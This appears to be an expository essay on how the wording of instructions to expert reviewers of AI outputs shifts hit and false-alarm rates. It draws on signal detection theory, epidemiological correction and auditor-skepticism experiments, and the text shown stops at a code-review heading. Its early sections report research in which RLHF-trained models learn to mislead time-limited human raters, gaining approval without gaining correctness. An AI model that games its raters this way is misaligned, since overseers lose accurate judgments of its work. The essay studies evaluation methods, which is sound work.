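# Flaw-seeking versus holistic instructions for expert reviewers of model outputs

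## The two instructions and the two kinds of mistake

Developers of AI systems often have experts regrade a sample of model outputs that ordinary raters or an automated judge have already graded. The expert's verdict becomes the reference label, which the developer treats as correct when measuring the ordinary raters' accuracy. The developer can word the expert's task in two broad ways. Under a holistic instruction, the expert judges an output's overall quality or acceptability, with no special direction to search for errors. Under a flaw-seeking instruction, the expert's task is to find errors, either in general or of a named kind. Under both instructions, the expert can mistakenly pass an output that contains an error or condemn one that is sound. The wording may change how often each kind of mistake happens.

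*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical example of an error that is easy to miss. ChatGPT was asked to write a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses any file outside the directory "/safedir". Its program worked out the file's absolute path and used startswith() to check that the path begins with "/safedir". A check like this handles obvious cases correctly, accepting "/safedir/report.txt" and rejecting "/etc/passwd". But it also accepts "/safedir_private/keys.txt", which is in a different directory whose name begins with the same letters. A symbolic link, which is a file inside the directory that points somewhere else, can also get around the check.

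A holistic instruction for this program might read: "Read the request and the program, and decide whether the program is an acceptable answer overall." A flaw-seeking instruction might read: "This program may contain a security error. Look for any way to open a file outside /safedir. Quote the line at fault and explain the problem. If you find no error, mark the program as sound." An expert who knows about attacks on file paths could catch the error under either instruction. Under the holistic one, however, the program's tidy layout and correct handling of ordinary files count in its favor, and nothing directs the expert to the line that fails. This flaw-seeking instruction is also unusually specific, since it almost identifies the fault, and people who write real instructions rarely know where the error is.

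### Why experts grade outputs a second time

Many language models are trained partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate outputs, a second model called the reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the language model is trained to score well on those predictions. This process doesn't measure correctness directly, so if raters overlook a certain kind of mistake or favor confident prose, a model can raise its score by exploiting that weakness rather than by giving more correct answers.

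Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then had people judge outputs from before and after the training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. In one of the question-answering setups, raters accepted 41% of wrong answers before the training and 65% after it. For wrong programs, the share rose from 30% to 48%. The researchers could measure this only because they could check the raters' judgments against a better standard, which was answers settled by three to five people without a time limit and a set of tests for each program. They note that verdicts from untimed experts typically serve as the true standard but cost too much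 for large-scale use, so a developer can usually afford them only for a sample.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a serious objection to these figures in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They went through the study's code and found that it had cut the passages so short that in about 86–88% of cases the model could not have worked out the right answer. The reward model never saw the passage. Under those conditions, a model has little chance of learning to be right, though it can still learn to sound right. When the critics gave both models the full text and moved to a newer base model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human ratings. They agree with the original study that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, so the open question is how strongly that incentive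 acts in ordinary training. Preference training may also strengthen a related habit, agreeing with whatever the user believes, but *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the existing evidence for this as mostly observational.

The case for a second grading does not depend on settling this dispute. McAleese and colleagues trained a model to criticize outputs, and it found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked "flawless". *The AI Research Assistant* (2026), written by a mathematician, describes an AI-generated bound that looked convincing but treated a function's second derivative as constant, when the assumption was only that it kept the same sign. Detailed checking exposed the mistake after a quick reading had missed it.

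Expertise doesn't guarantee that the second grader will see the problem either. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply with an error. Their task was to edit and send replies, which is closer to judging whether a draft is acceptable than to looking for mistakes.

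### What a flaw-seeking instruction contains

Instructions to look for errors usually combine several elements, each of which could affect a reviewer differently. A study that changes them all at once cannot show which one caused a difference in the reviews.

The mildest ingredient is a general warning. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told evaluators that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". This warning gives evaluators some information about the base rate (the true share of flawed outputs in the set), but none about where the flaws are. It does not seem to be strong protection by itself. In one of their studies, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Every participant had received the warning, so the study cannot show whether they would have done worse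 without it.

An instruction can also name a class of error, which tells the reviewer what to look for. A checklist names many classes and sets the order in which to check them. One reason to use a checklist is that reviewers tend to confuse separate questions. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people evaluated several chatbots over three rounds and often confused correctness, relevance, bias, groundedness and consistency with one another. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues such as fluency and accepted well-formed wrong answers as credible. They moved from rating scales to checklists during the study, but the tasks changed too, so the results are weak evidence of what the checklists achieved.

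An instruction can also require reviewers to mark and explain each error. In the format McAleese and colleagues used, every comment is attached to a quoted passage of the output. This is extra work, but it lets someone else check each complaint.

Requiring a number of criticisms ("list at least three weaknesses") is a different kind of demand because it applies even when there are fewer to find. McAleese and colleagues did something similar with their AI critic, using a search step that raised a critique's score for each additional passage it highlighted. They found that longer critiques covered more of the real problems but were also more likely to contain nitpicks and invented bugs.

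The last common ingredient is an adversarial role. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) includes two prompts for AI graders. In the neutral prompt, the grader analyzes whether a solution is logically sound and reaches the right answer, pointing to flaws "where applicable". In the other, the grader plays "a strict grader who pretends not to know much math" and must not fill any gap in the proof. The neutral prompt concerns only correctness, so it is not quite holistic in the sense used here, but it leaves open whether the solution has flaws. The strict role also widens what counts as a flaw to include omitted steps that an expert would readily fill in. Auditing standards have long dealt with a similar choice of starting attitude.

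### Measuring both kinds of mistake

A reviewer who flags every output as flawed catches every error, so comparing two instructions requires a false-alarm rate as well as a hit rate. The hit rate, H, is the share of flawed outputs that the reviewer flags. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer flags. The test set must therefore contain both flawed and sound outputs. The entry on signal detection in OECS, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes testing only one kind of output as a surprisingly common mistake in published research.

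Signal detection theory, which took its modern form in the early 1950s, separates how well people tell two things apart from how ready they are to say yes. In a rough application to reviewing, each output leaves the reviewer with some amount of suspicion. Flawed outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but the two groups overlap. An unusual but sound program may look wrong, and the startswith() program may arouse no suspicion at all. The reviewer flags an output when suspicion passes a threshold, called the criterion. Lowering the criterion catches more flawed outputs but also flags more sound ones. Catching more flawed outputs while flagging fewer sound ones requires reducing the overlap, for instance by knowing more or looking in better places.

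Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

and the criterion is

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer cannot tell flawed outputs from sound ones, and larger values mean the reviewer tells them apart better. A c of 0 means the reviewer has no bias for or against flagging outputs, a positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to flag them, and a negative c means the reviewer flags them readily.

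The encyclopedia entry compares two imaginary people taking a recognition test for faces they have seen before. The first has a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, and the second has rates of 98% and 50%. Both have a d′ of about 2, so they remember equally well, but the second says "yes" more readily. On a test with equal numbers of old and new faces, this difference gives the first a score of 84% correct and the second 74%, which makes the first seem to have the better memory.

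Instructions can produce this kind of difference. Stanislaw and Todorov cite jury research in which the definition of reasonable doubt given to jurors changed their willingness to convict but not their ability to tell guilty defendants from innocent ones. They also describe radiologists who discovered that colleagues were reading the same X-rays with different thresholds. The radiologists were then told to go through all the images with a liberal criterion and re-examine the positive ones with a conservative one.

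The formulas hold only if suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for both groups of outputs. If it doesn't, d′ can change when only the criterion has moved. A single pair of hit and false-alarm rates isn't enough to detect this problem, but graded answers can reveal it, such as reviewers' ratings from 1 to 6 of their confidence that an output is flawed. Each possible cut-off on the scale gives its own pair of rates, and these pairs trace a curve of hits against false alarms. The area under the curve measures discrimination without depending on where any one reviewer sets the criterion.

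### A worked example with 1,000 outputs

Suppose that experts review 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are flawed. The figures below are hypothetical.

| | Holistic instruction | Flaw-seeking instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (H) | 45% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate (F) | 10% | 25% |
| Flawed outputs flagged, of 100 | 45 | 70 |
| Sound outputs flagged, of 900 | 90 | 225 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.16 | 1.20 |
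| Criterion (c) | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| Share of all outputs flagged | 13.5% | 29.5% |

The flaw-seeking instruction raises detection from 45 flawed outputs to 70, but d′ hardly changes. Nearly all of the difference lies in the criterion. The 25 additional hits come with 135 more false alarms, or about five for each additional error caught. The share of flagged outputs that are flawed falls from a third under the holistic instruction to less than a quarter under the flaw-seeking one.

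Whether the trade is worth making depends on how the flags are used. If an engineer will check each flag and can dismiss the bad ones with little effort, 135 extra false alarms may be acceptable. If the flags become reference labels, each false alarm lowers the score of an ordinary rater who correctly passed the output.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The holistic reviewers give the right verdict on 85.5% of outputs and the flaw-seeking reviewers on 74.5%, but a reviewer who passed everything without reading it would score 90%. The ranking also depends on how many outputs are flawed. If half of them were, the same hit and false-alarm rates would give 67.5% for the holistic reviewers and 72.5% for the flaw-seeking ones. The two instructions give equal accuracy when 37.5% of outputs are flawed. Researchers who test on a set where half the outputs are flawed can therefore choose an instruction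 that lowers overall accuracy on ordinary outputs.

Reviewers who discriminate well can also over-flag. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) compared a panel of AI models with an expert's labels on 500 English translations from Pali. The panel caught 97.4% of the errors the expert had labeled, but only 64.5% of its flags matched the expert's error labels. This implies about 102 false alarms among 310 valid translations, a false-alarm rate of 33%. By the formula above, d′ is about 2.4, twice the value in the worked example. The set was deliberately rich in errors, with 190 in 500. At a base rate of 10%, only about a quarter of the same panel's flags would be correct.

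### From flags to an estimated flaw rate

Developers often want to know how many of a model's outputs are flawed, and the obvious estimate is the share that reviewers flag. In the example this gives 13.5% under one instruction and 29.5% under the other, when the true figure is 10%. The reason is that the flagged outputs come from two sources. If p is the base rate, then

apparent rate = pH + (1 − p)F

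where the first term counts the hits and the second counts the false alarms. When most outputs are sound, even a modest false-alarm rate has a great many outputs to act on.

Rearranging the formula gives a correction that epidemiologists call the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after two authors who proposed it in 1978 for medical screening tests:

estimated p = (apparent rate − F) / (H − F)

For the holistic reviewers this is (13.5 − 10) / (45 − 10), and for the flaw-seeking reviewers it is (29.5 − 25) / (70 − 25). Both equal 10%, so a developer who knows H and F can recover the true rate under either instruction. But the correction fixes only the total. It does not identify which 225 of the flaw-seeking reviewers' 295 flags are false, so it cannot turn the individual verdicts into good reference labels.

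It also depends on where H and F were measured. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, stress that the two rates must carry over to the setting where they are applied. An instruction is part of that setting. If a developer measured H and F under the holistic instruction and then applied them to flags from flaw-seeking reviewers, the estimate would be 56%. Applying rates measured under the flaw-seeking instruction to flags from holistic reviewers would give minus 26%. The developer would know that a negative rate was wrong, but could easily mistake 56% for a real result.

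Even with matching rates, the estimate can be very uncertain. Edwards and colleagues give the example of a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infected people and cleared 31 of 32 uninfected people. Correcting for the test's errors gives an estimate of 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty arises because the false-alarm rate was estimated from only 32 uninfected people. A developer whose model is usually right faces the same difficulty, because when flaws are rare, the accuracy of the estimate depends mainly on having enough outputs that are known to be sound.

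Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply the correction to AI judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Translated into flaw rates, their result is that the apparent rate is too high when flaws are rare and too low when they are common. The apparent rate is correct when the true rate equals F / (F + 1 − H). In the worked example, this is 15% for the holistic reviewers and 45% for the flaw-seeking ones, so flaw-seeking reviewers would overstate the flaw rate for a much wider range of models.

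The correction fails when H equals F, because flags then carry no information about flaws, and it is unstable when the two are close. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance of the estimate grows with the inverse square of H − F, so halving the gap quadruples the variance. The same paper notes that comparisons between two models can be badly wrong if reviewers' hit and false-alarm rates differ between the models but the analyst assumes they are the same.

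### Why an instruction might change the result

A flaw-seeking instruction could affect a reviewer in at least five ways, which produce different patterns in the data. Some of these patterns are easiest to see by working out how many false alarms it would take to raise the holistic reviewers' hits from 45 to 70.

The reviewer may simply lower the criterion. They read the same lines and have the same doubts as before, but report more of those doubts. Hits and false alarms rise together, and d′ does not change. With d′ fixed at the holistic value of 1.16, reaching 70 hits would produce about 237 false alarms, which is very close to the 225 in the worked example. If reviewers gave confidence ratings, their curve of hits against false alarms would be the same under both instructions.

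The instruction may instead direct attention to the right place. An expert told to check whether a path can escape its directory will test "/safedir_private", see the escape succeed, and have no reason to become harsher about programs that pass the test. In the ideal case, hits rise to 70 while false alarms stay at 90, and d′ rises to about 1.8. The gain should be limited to the named class of error, and experts may even catch fewer errors of other kinds because they pay less attention to them. Choosing the class well is the hard part. In the study by Wen and colleagues, people judging programs often searched first for code that would fail on edge cases, such as reading past the end of a list, and the models trained on approval made fewer errors of that easily spotted kind.

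Another possibility is that the reviewer searches for longer. Reviewers would then find more errors because they read more of the output carefully, and the advantage should shrink or vanish if all reviewers have the same amount of time. False alarms may also rise, since reviewers could wrongly suspect an error in each additional line they read. Extra time does not always help, though. Wen and colleagues found that people spent slightly longer on programs from the approval-trained model than on programs from the model before that training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, but still misjudged more of them (46% against 31%).

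A flaw-seeking instruction can also end the search early, because a reviewer asked to find an error may feel finished after finding one. This doesn't lower the hit rate when each output has at most one flaw, and it does little harm when the verdict is a plain accept or reject. It matters when outputs have several flaws of unequal weight. A reviewer who notices a misleading comment at the top of the file program might reject it and never reach the startswith() line. If reviewers do stop early, serious errors should go unreported more often when the output also contains a trivial one. Requiring reviewers to mark every error should weaken the effect. To detect it, researchers have to record which error the reviewer named, as McAleese and colleagues did when they scored whether each critique included a particular bug specified in advance.

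Finally, the reviewer may feel pressure to report something, especially if the instruction implies there is something to report. Complaints made to satisfy the instruction are about as likely for sound outputs as for flawed ones. If the holistic reviewers reached 70 hits purely by adding random complaints, they would produce about 458 false alarms, and d′ would fall to 0.5. These complaints would tend to be trivial, and if the instruction set a quota, their number would cluster around it.

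*SnapJudge* (2026) uses an unusually direct flaw-seeking instruction, telling its AI judge that the task is not to decide whether a proof "has a problem" and then adding "It does." As a safeguard, the judge grades the severity of the problems and may give a low score if a genuine search turns up only minor ones. On 17 proofs that reviewers had faulted and 13 that reviewers had described as correct, the judge scored a flawed proof above a correct one with probability 0.81, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.2 if the assumptions behind d′ hold. The figure is rough because there were only 30 proofs, but it suggests that presupposing a flaw need not ruin discrimination when the answer is a grade instead of a yes or no.

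These mechanisms can operate together, and a mixture may be hard to recognize. Suppose a flaw-seeking instruction directed attention well, raising the hit rate from 45% to 64% with no new false alarms, but also led reviewers to invent a complaint about one in six of the outputs they would otherwise have passed. The hit rate would then be 70% and the false-alarm rate 25%, the same as in the worked example, where a lower criterion seemed to explain nearly everything. Both accounts produce the same rates, but reading the complaints could distinguish them, because in the mixed case about six of every 70 hits would rest on an invented complaint and miss the real error.

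## Experiments with auditors on professional skepticism

An auditor examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they contain a material misstatement, an error or fraud large enough to matter to investors. As in regrading model outputs, the auditor has limited time to find the flaws in a polished document that someone else produced and that is probably mostly sound. An auditor can also make both kinds of mistake, by passing fraudulent accounts or by suspecting an honest client. Accounting researchers have long argued about which starting attitude is best for auditors, and one experiment with very experienced auditors measured how an added instruction affected both kinds of mistake.

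### Neutrality and presumptive doubt

Auditing standards require professional skepticism. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards many countries use, defines it as an attitude that combines a questioning mind, alertness to signs of possible misstatement and a critical assessment of the evidence. This requirement already differs from a holistic instruction because the auditor must always watch for errors. The dispute is over what the auditor should assume about the managers who prepared the accounts. Neutrality means assuming neither honesty nor dishonesty, while presumptive doubt means assuming some carelessness or dishonesty until evidence shows otherwise. Starting from doubt should lower the auditor's threshold for raising a concern.

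In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) requires auditors to be neutral about management's honesty, and its wording has become more balanced. The older standard, *AS 1015*, required auditors to assume neither dishonesty nor "unquestioned honesty", which left room to assume ordinary honesty. Under *AS 1000* (2024), professional skepticism includes "not assuming that management is honest or dishonest".

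The IAASB recently revised its fraud standard, ISA 240, for audits of periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026. The old version told auditors to stay skeptical despite their past experience of the managers' honesty and integrity. IAASB staff explain in *Professional Skepticism in the Fraud and Going Concern Standards* (2025) that the board deleted the reference to past experience so that auditors would approach each audit with a "fresh pair of eyes". The revised standard also forbids auditors to design procedures that favor evidence supporting management or leave out evidence that may contradict it. Both parts of that rule guard against being too easy on the client. The IAASB's fact sheet (2025) gives a more symmetrical version, in which procedures must not favor either corroborating or contradicting evidence.

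Some commenters on the draft wanted the board to ask for a "suspicious mindset" and use stronger verbs such as "challenge". According to the IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2025), the board refused because such language would blur the distinction between an ordinary audit and a forensic one, which investigates whether fraud took place. It did delete a sentence that let auditors accept documents as genuine unless they had reason to think otherwise. Accounting firms objected that the deletion might seem to widen their duties, while regulators wanted the board to remove the same idea from its general standard too. The current standards therefore require auditors to look for problems without presuming that any exist.

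*Auditors' Professional Skepticism* (Quadackers, Groot and Wright, 2014) compared neutrality and presumptive doubt in 96 auditors, from seniors to partners, at one large firm in the Netherlands. Each auditor completed a skepticism scale that reflects neutrality and a scale of trust in other people, which the researchers reversed to measure presumptive doubt. The auditors then judged a case in which the client's internal controls posed either a higher or a lower risk. Presumptive doubt was a better predictor than neutrality of how skeptical their judgments were, particularly when the risk was higher. The researchers took this as support for presumptive doubt, on the grounds that the standards call for more skepticism when risk is higher.

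That conclusion doesn't settle how to instruct a reviewer. The study measured attitudes the auditors already had. Distrustful auditors may differ from trusting ones in many other ways, so telling a trusting auditor to presume dishonesty might not produce the judgments a distrustful auditor makes unprompted. The study also measured how skeptical the judgments were, such as how likely the auditors thought fraud was, and a more skeptical judgment is better only if something is actually wrong.

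### Why experienced auditors may avoid accusations

A junior auditor who reasonably spends two extra days checking an odd invoice may find an innocent explanation, leaving the audit over budget and the client annoyed. Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016), in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, tested experimentally how supervisors evaluate staff in this position. Supervisors rewarded skepticism that uncovered a misstatement but penalized equally appropriate skepticism that found none. According to the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), they penalized it even when the auditor had kept them informed and they had approved the extra work.

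The penalty has proved hard to remove. A later team repeated the experiment in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism: A Replication and a Failed Attempt at Mitigation* and got the same result but, as the title indicates, failed to reduce the penalty. Trying to offset it by rewarding good skepticism regardless of the outcome can backfire. In three experiments by Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer, which NC State (2021) summarizes, auditors who received such a reward could become less skeptical on later tasks that contained warning signs. The researchers suggest that the auditors saw the reward as an unexpectedly good result and became averse to risking it.

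In *Improving Experienced Auditors' Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives*, Hobson, Mayew and colleagues (2017) argue that years of auditing experience teach auditors to avoid false accusations rather than to judge fraud as accurately as possible. A false accusation immediately harms the person who makes it, while a missed fraud may never come to light. Auditors therefore learn to explain warning signs away. The researchers think much of this happens unconsciously through motivated reasoning, in which people accept evidence for the conclusion they prefer and criticize evidence against it, while believing they are being objective.

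Other evidence on experience is mixed. Hobson and colleagues cite research in which auditors became more reluctant skeptics over their careers. But IFAC describes a 2015 study in which more experienced auditors were generally more skeptical, although some became less skeptical in mid-career.

Expert graders of model outputs could have quite different incentives from auditors, because they don't lose a client by marking an AI-written program as wrong. If an expert's criterion for reporting a flaw is not unusually high to begin with, an instruction meant to lower it has less to correct and may simply add false alarms. Graders who must write a long justification for each complaint, or defend it to an annoyed engineer, may face pressures closer to an auditor's.

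### An instruction about the CEO's discomfort

Hobson and colleagues wanted an instruction that would make warning signs harder to explain away. They recruited 31 current and retired audit professionals, mostly partners or directors, who averaged about 24 years' experience. Each judged four companies from a set of ten, five of which the researchers classed as fraudulent. They classed a company as fraudulent if it had later restated the results in question and the restatement involved fraud or led to a regulatory investigation or a class-action lawsuit. The researchers dropped three judgments because the auditor already knew of problems at the company, which left 121.

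For each company, the auditors received a short description, the basic financial statements and an excerpt, averaging about seven minutes, of the chief executive answering analysts' questions on an earnings call. Some auditors had only the transcript, while others also had the audio. All the auditors noted any "red flags", meaning remarks that seemed suspicious or needed investigation, and explained why. They then judged whether fraud was more likely than not.

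All the auditors read a note that said research had identified cues in a CEO's words and manner that can help detect deception. A randomly chosen half also read that one such cue is cognitive dissonance, the "negative, uncomfortable emotion" people feel when they say something they know is untrue, and that people in this state feel "uncomfortable, uneasy, and bothered". They were not told how to recognize the discomfort in speech, and they received no further information about the company. After each verdict, they also rated how much dissonance the CEO had felt, which would have kept the cue in mind for the next company.

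The table gives the results. The values of d′ (how well the auditors told the two groups of companies apart) and c (how much evidence they required) were calculated from the published percentages.

| | No added instruction | Dissonance instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud companies judged fraudulent | 13 of 30 (43%) | 23 of 33 (70%) |
| Non-fraud companies judged fraudulent | 5 of 29 (17%) | 8 of 29 (28%) |
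| Correct verdicts overall | 37 of 59 (63%) | 44 of 62 (71%) |
| Sensitivity (d′) | about 0.78 | about 1.11 |
| Criterion (c) | about 0.57 | about 0.03 |

Without the instruction, the auditors behaved much as the theory predicts. They cleared 83% of the non-fraud companies but caught 43% of the frauds, a rate that did not differ significantly from chance. The instruction raised the share of frauds caught to 70%, a significant improvement. The share of non-fraud companies cleared fell to 72%, but this drop was not significant.

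### Better discrimination or a lower criterion

The clearest change in the table is in the criterion. The uninstructed auditors were reluctant to call a company fraudulent, doing so in only 31% of cases although half of the companies were frauds. The instructed auditors did so in 50% of cases and showed almost no bias either way.

It is harder to establish whether the auditors also became better at telling the companies apart. If the instruction had changed only their criterion and left d′ at 0.78, a 70% hit rate would have come with about 12 false alarms on the 29 non-fraud companies. If it had improved discrimination enough to catch the extra frauds without adding false alarms, there would have been five, the same as without the instruction. There were eight, about halfway between.

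The difference between eight false alarms and five is too small to support a firm conclusion in either direction. A rough 95% confidence interval for the change in the false-alarm rate runs from a fall of about 11 percentage points to a rise of about 32, so the nonsignificant result does not rule out a large increase. The experiment would have needed about 250 judgments of non-fraud companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 17% to 28%.

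The apparent gain in d′, about 0.33 with a standard error of roughly 0.5, is just as uncertain. These calculations treat the pooled verdicts as independent, although each auditor contributed up to four. Pooling auditors with different criteria can also distort d′, so the values in the table are approximate.

The red flags provide some evidence that the instruction did more than make auditors harsher. Hobson and colleagues had coders who had not seen the auditors' answers identify which of the CEO's sentences concerned the subject of the fraud, such as revenue if the company had inflated it. At the five fraud companies, uninstructed auditors flagged 21% of these sentences, and instructed auditors flagged 32%. Both groups wrongly flagged about 15–16% of the other sentences. By the same rough calculation as before, d′ for sentences rises from about 0.2 to 0.6.

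This is the pattern expected from better-directed attention. It is also more useful to an audit team, which can investigate a particular account more easily than a general suspicion. But the statistical support is modest. The gain on fraud-related sentences was significant on a one-tailed test (p = 0.03), while the difference in the instruction's effect between the two kinds of sentence was not quite significant (p = 0.06). The 1,840 sentence judgments came from the same 31 people, and the classification of sentences as fraud-related was partly subjective. The analysis leaves out the non-fraud companies, where any red flag is a false one.

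The researchers also counted the characters that auditors typed when describing red flags, as a sign of how much knowledge they were applying. For non-fraud companies, the average was almost identical with and without the instruction, at 169 and 170 characters. For fraud companies, it was 361 with the instruction and 255 without, though that difference was only marginally significant. The instruction apparently didn't lead auditors to describe more red flags at non-fraud companies. They may still have taken the same red flags more seriously when reaching a verdict, which is what a lower criterion would cause.

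### How far the auditing result carries over

The instruction named a specific cue, and the researchers had picked companies for which that cue was mostly valid. In earlier work, three of them had measured signs of dissonance in the CEOs' voices. For this experiment they chose eight companies in which those signs were clearly stronger among the frauds, and added two in which the pattern was reversed. Instructions for graders of model outputs can seldom rely on a cue that is mostly valid, and a badly chosen one could lower d′.

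The auditors may not have used the cue as the researchers intended. If they were listening for discomfort, the audio should have helped, but the researchers found no effect of the audio, either alone or combined with the instruction. The transcripts kept every "um" and "ah", and the sample was small for a test of this kind, so the cue may still have worked as planned. But the instruction could also have worked by making suspicion feel legitimate.

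Both groups had to look for red flags, had read that certain cues help detect deception, and were asked to imagine that they were the partner in charge of the audit. The experiment therefore compares a general flaw-seeking instruction with a more specific one, and neither group received a holistic instruction. The low hit rate without the cue suggests that asking experts to list problems doesn't make them willing to act on the problems they list.

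During training, the auditors also learned that half of the companies in the larger set had restated their earnings because of fraud, and that two of their four would most likely be frauds. Hobson and colleagues consider whether the instructed group simply assumed a higher rate of fraud. They respond mainly that the extra accusations fell mostly on fraud companies, with no significant increase for the others, but this relies on the same imprecise comparison of five false alarms with eight. The sentence results are better evidence against this explanation, because nobody had told the auditors how many sentences concerned a fraud.

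The instruction also looks better at a base rate of one half than it would if frauds were rarer. In both groups, a fraud company was about 2.5 times as likely as a non-fraud company to be accused. At any given base rate, the instruction would therefore produce more accusations without changing the share that were correct. Given the observed accusation rates, it would reduce overall accuracy wherever fewer than about 28% of companies were frauds.

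The instruction's effect also seems to depend on expertise. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave the same instruction to auditing students who had completed internships. The students caught 47% of the frauds with the instruction and 50% without it, and neither figure was better than chance. Hobson and colleagues suggest that the instruction helps experienced auditors use knowledge that students lack. The students may also have had no learned reluctance for the instruction to overcome. If either explanation is right, it is risky to test an instruction on cheap, inexperienced raters and assume that experts will respond the same way.

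### Warnings, prompts and mindsets

Experienced auditors may respond less to a general warning than to a well-chosen cue, though the warning is easier to write. In the experiment in *Fraud risk assessments and auditors' professional skepticism*, auditors began with an assessment that the risk of fraud was low, moderate or high, while a control group had no information about the risk. Overall, skepticism rose with the stated risk, but senior auditors were no more skeptical after a high-risk assessment than with no information. Junior staff were generally more skeptical than seniors. Auditors told that the risk was low were less skeptical than those who knew nothing about it, so telling graders that a model is usually right may make them less skeptical too.

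Pointing out the problem does not always work either. IFAC describes a 2014 study by Brazel and colleagues in which auditors were generally insensitive to a red flag for fraud. A prompt that helped them identify it made a difference only when they had already assessed the engagement's fraud risk as high, rather than low or medium. The effect of a specific instruction may therefore depend on whether the reviewer already believes an error is reasonably likely.

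The person giving the instruction can matter too. Carpenter and Reimers (2013), in *Professional Skepticism*, varied how strongly an audit partner emphasized skepticism and how many signs of fraud the case contained. According to IFAC's summary, audit managers under a partner who stressed skepticism identified fraud risk factors more effectively and efficiently, and chose more relevant tests. Unlike a line in a grading guide, a partner's instruction comes from someone with authority over the manager's career.

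Some audit firms train junior auditors by giving them their scores on a skepticism questionnaire and telling those with low scores to be more skeptical. Saiewitz, Dodgson and Doxey tested this practice in *Examining the Impact of Audit Firms' Use of Trait Skepticism Feedback* by varying who received a score and who was told to be more skeptical. A week after completing the questionnaire, participants examined two cases in which a customer's record of what it owed did not match the company's. The firms' practice increased skeptical actions and improved skeptical judgment. Because both cases contained a discrepancy, the study offers little information about whether the training would also have made auditors suspicious of records that matched.

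*An Experimental Examination of the Effects of Fraud Specialist and Audit Mindsets* (Chui, 2010) used a design that comes closer to separating discrimination from suspicion. Auditors usually ask whether the paperwork supports a transaction, while fraud specialists ask whether the transaction happened at all, since a careful fraudster will leave paperwork that looks complete. Chui put 85 senior accounting students into one of these mindsets before they assessed a case with either high or low fraud risk. A mindset that only made students more suspicious would raise the assessed risk in both cases, while one that improved discrimination would widen the gap between them. Chui concluded that the fraud-specialist mindset could improve risk assessment, and found preliminary evidence that it also changed how students mentally represented the problem.

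By contrast, the dissonance cue failed among students in the experiment by Hobson and colleagues, although the tasks were very different. Students can apply a new question to a set of records straight away, but they may need years of practice to read emotion in a CEO's answers. The fraud specialist's question is also easy to adapt to model outputs. A grader can ask whether a cited source exists and supports the claim, instead of whether the citation looks right.

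### When flawed work becomes rarer

An instruction may also fail to keep a reviewer's criterion steady over time. Richins, Trotman and Yang (2024), in *The effects of prevalence induced concept change on audit scepticism judgements*, begin by reporting that the inspectors who check auditors' work keep finding fault with roughly a third of what they review, even though other evidence suggests that audits have improved. One possible explanation is that people widen their idea of a problem as clear examples of it become rare.

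To test this, they asked 67 practicing auditors to read 100 short descriptions of audit work and decide whether each showed enough skepticism. The descriptions came in weak, medium and strong versions. For about half of the auditors, each version made up a third of the descriptions throughout. The others saw the same first 40 descriptions, but then strong descriptions replaced some of the weak ones, whose share fell to 15% and then to 5%.

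Over the last 60 descriptions, auditors who saw a stable mix passed 48.6% of the weak work, while those who saw less and less weak work passed 34.9%, a significant difference on a one-tailed test. The groups did not differ significantly on medium work (65.9% against 62.4%) or strong work (83.4% against 83.0%). So auditors in the changing group became stricter mainly about the cases that had divided auditors most evenly from the start. The estimate for weak work is noisy because the changing group saw only about five weak descriptions per auditor, against about 20 in the stable group. "Weak" was also a relative label, so the experiment cannot show which group's verdicts were closer to the truth.

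All of the auditors received the same instructions, including one to judge each description independently. If graders of model outputs behave similarly, their standards could tighten as a model improves, and the flaw rate they report would fall more slowly than the true rate. Richins and colleagues did not test a remedy, but they suggest regularly showing inspectors examples of both very good and very poor audits to keep their standards stable.

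## Experiments that tell code reviewers what to look for

In code review, one developer reads another's changes to a program, usually before they are adopted. The reviewer typically works alone in a tool that shows the old and new code side by side, and comments on particular lines. Code review resembles regrading model outputs more than auditing does, because the reviewer judges one finished piece of work and can point to the line at fault. Researchers can also plant a known flaw in a program, give reviewers different instructions, and count how many find it.

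### What reviewers notice without direction

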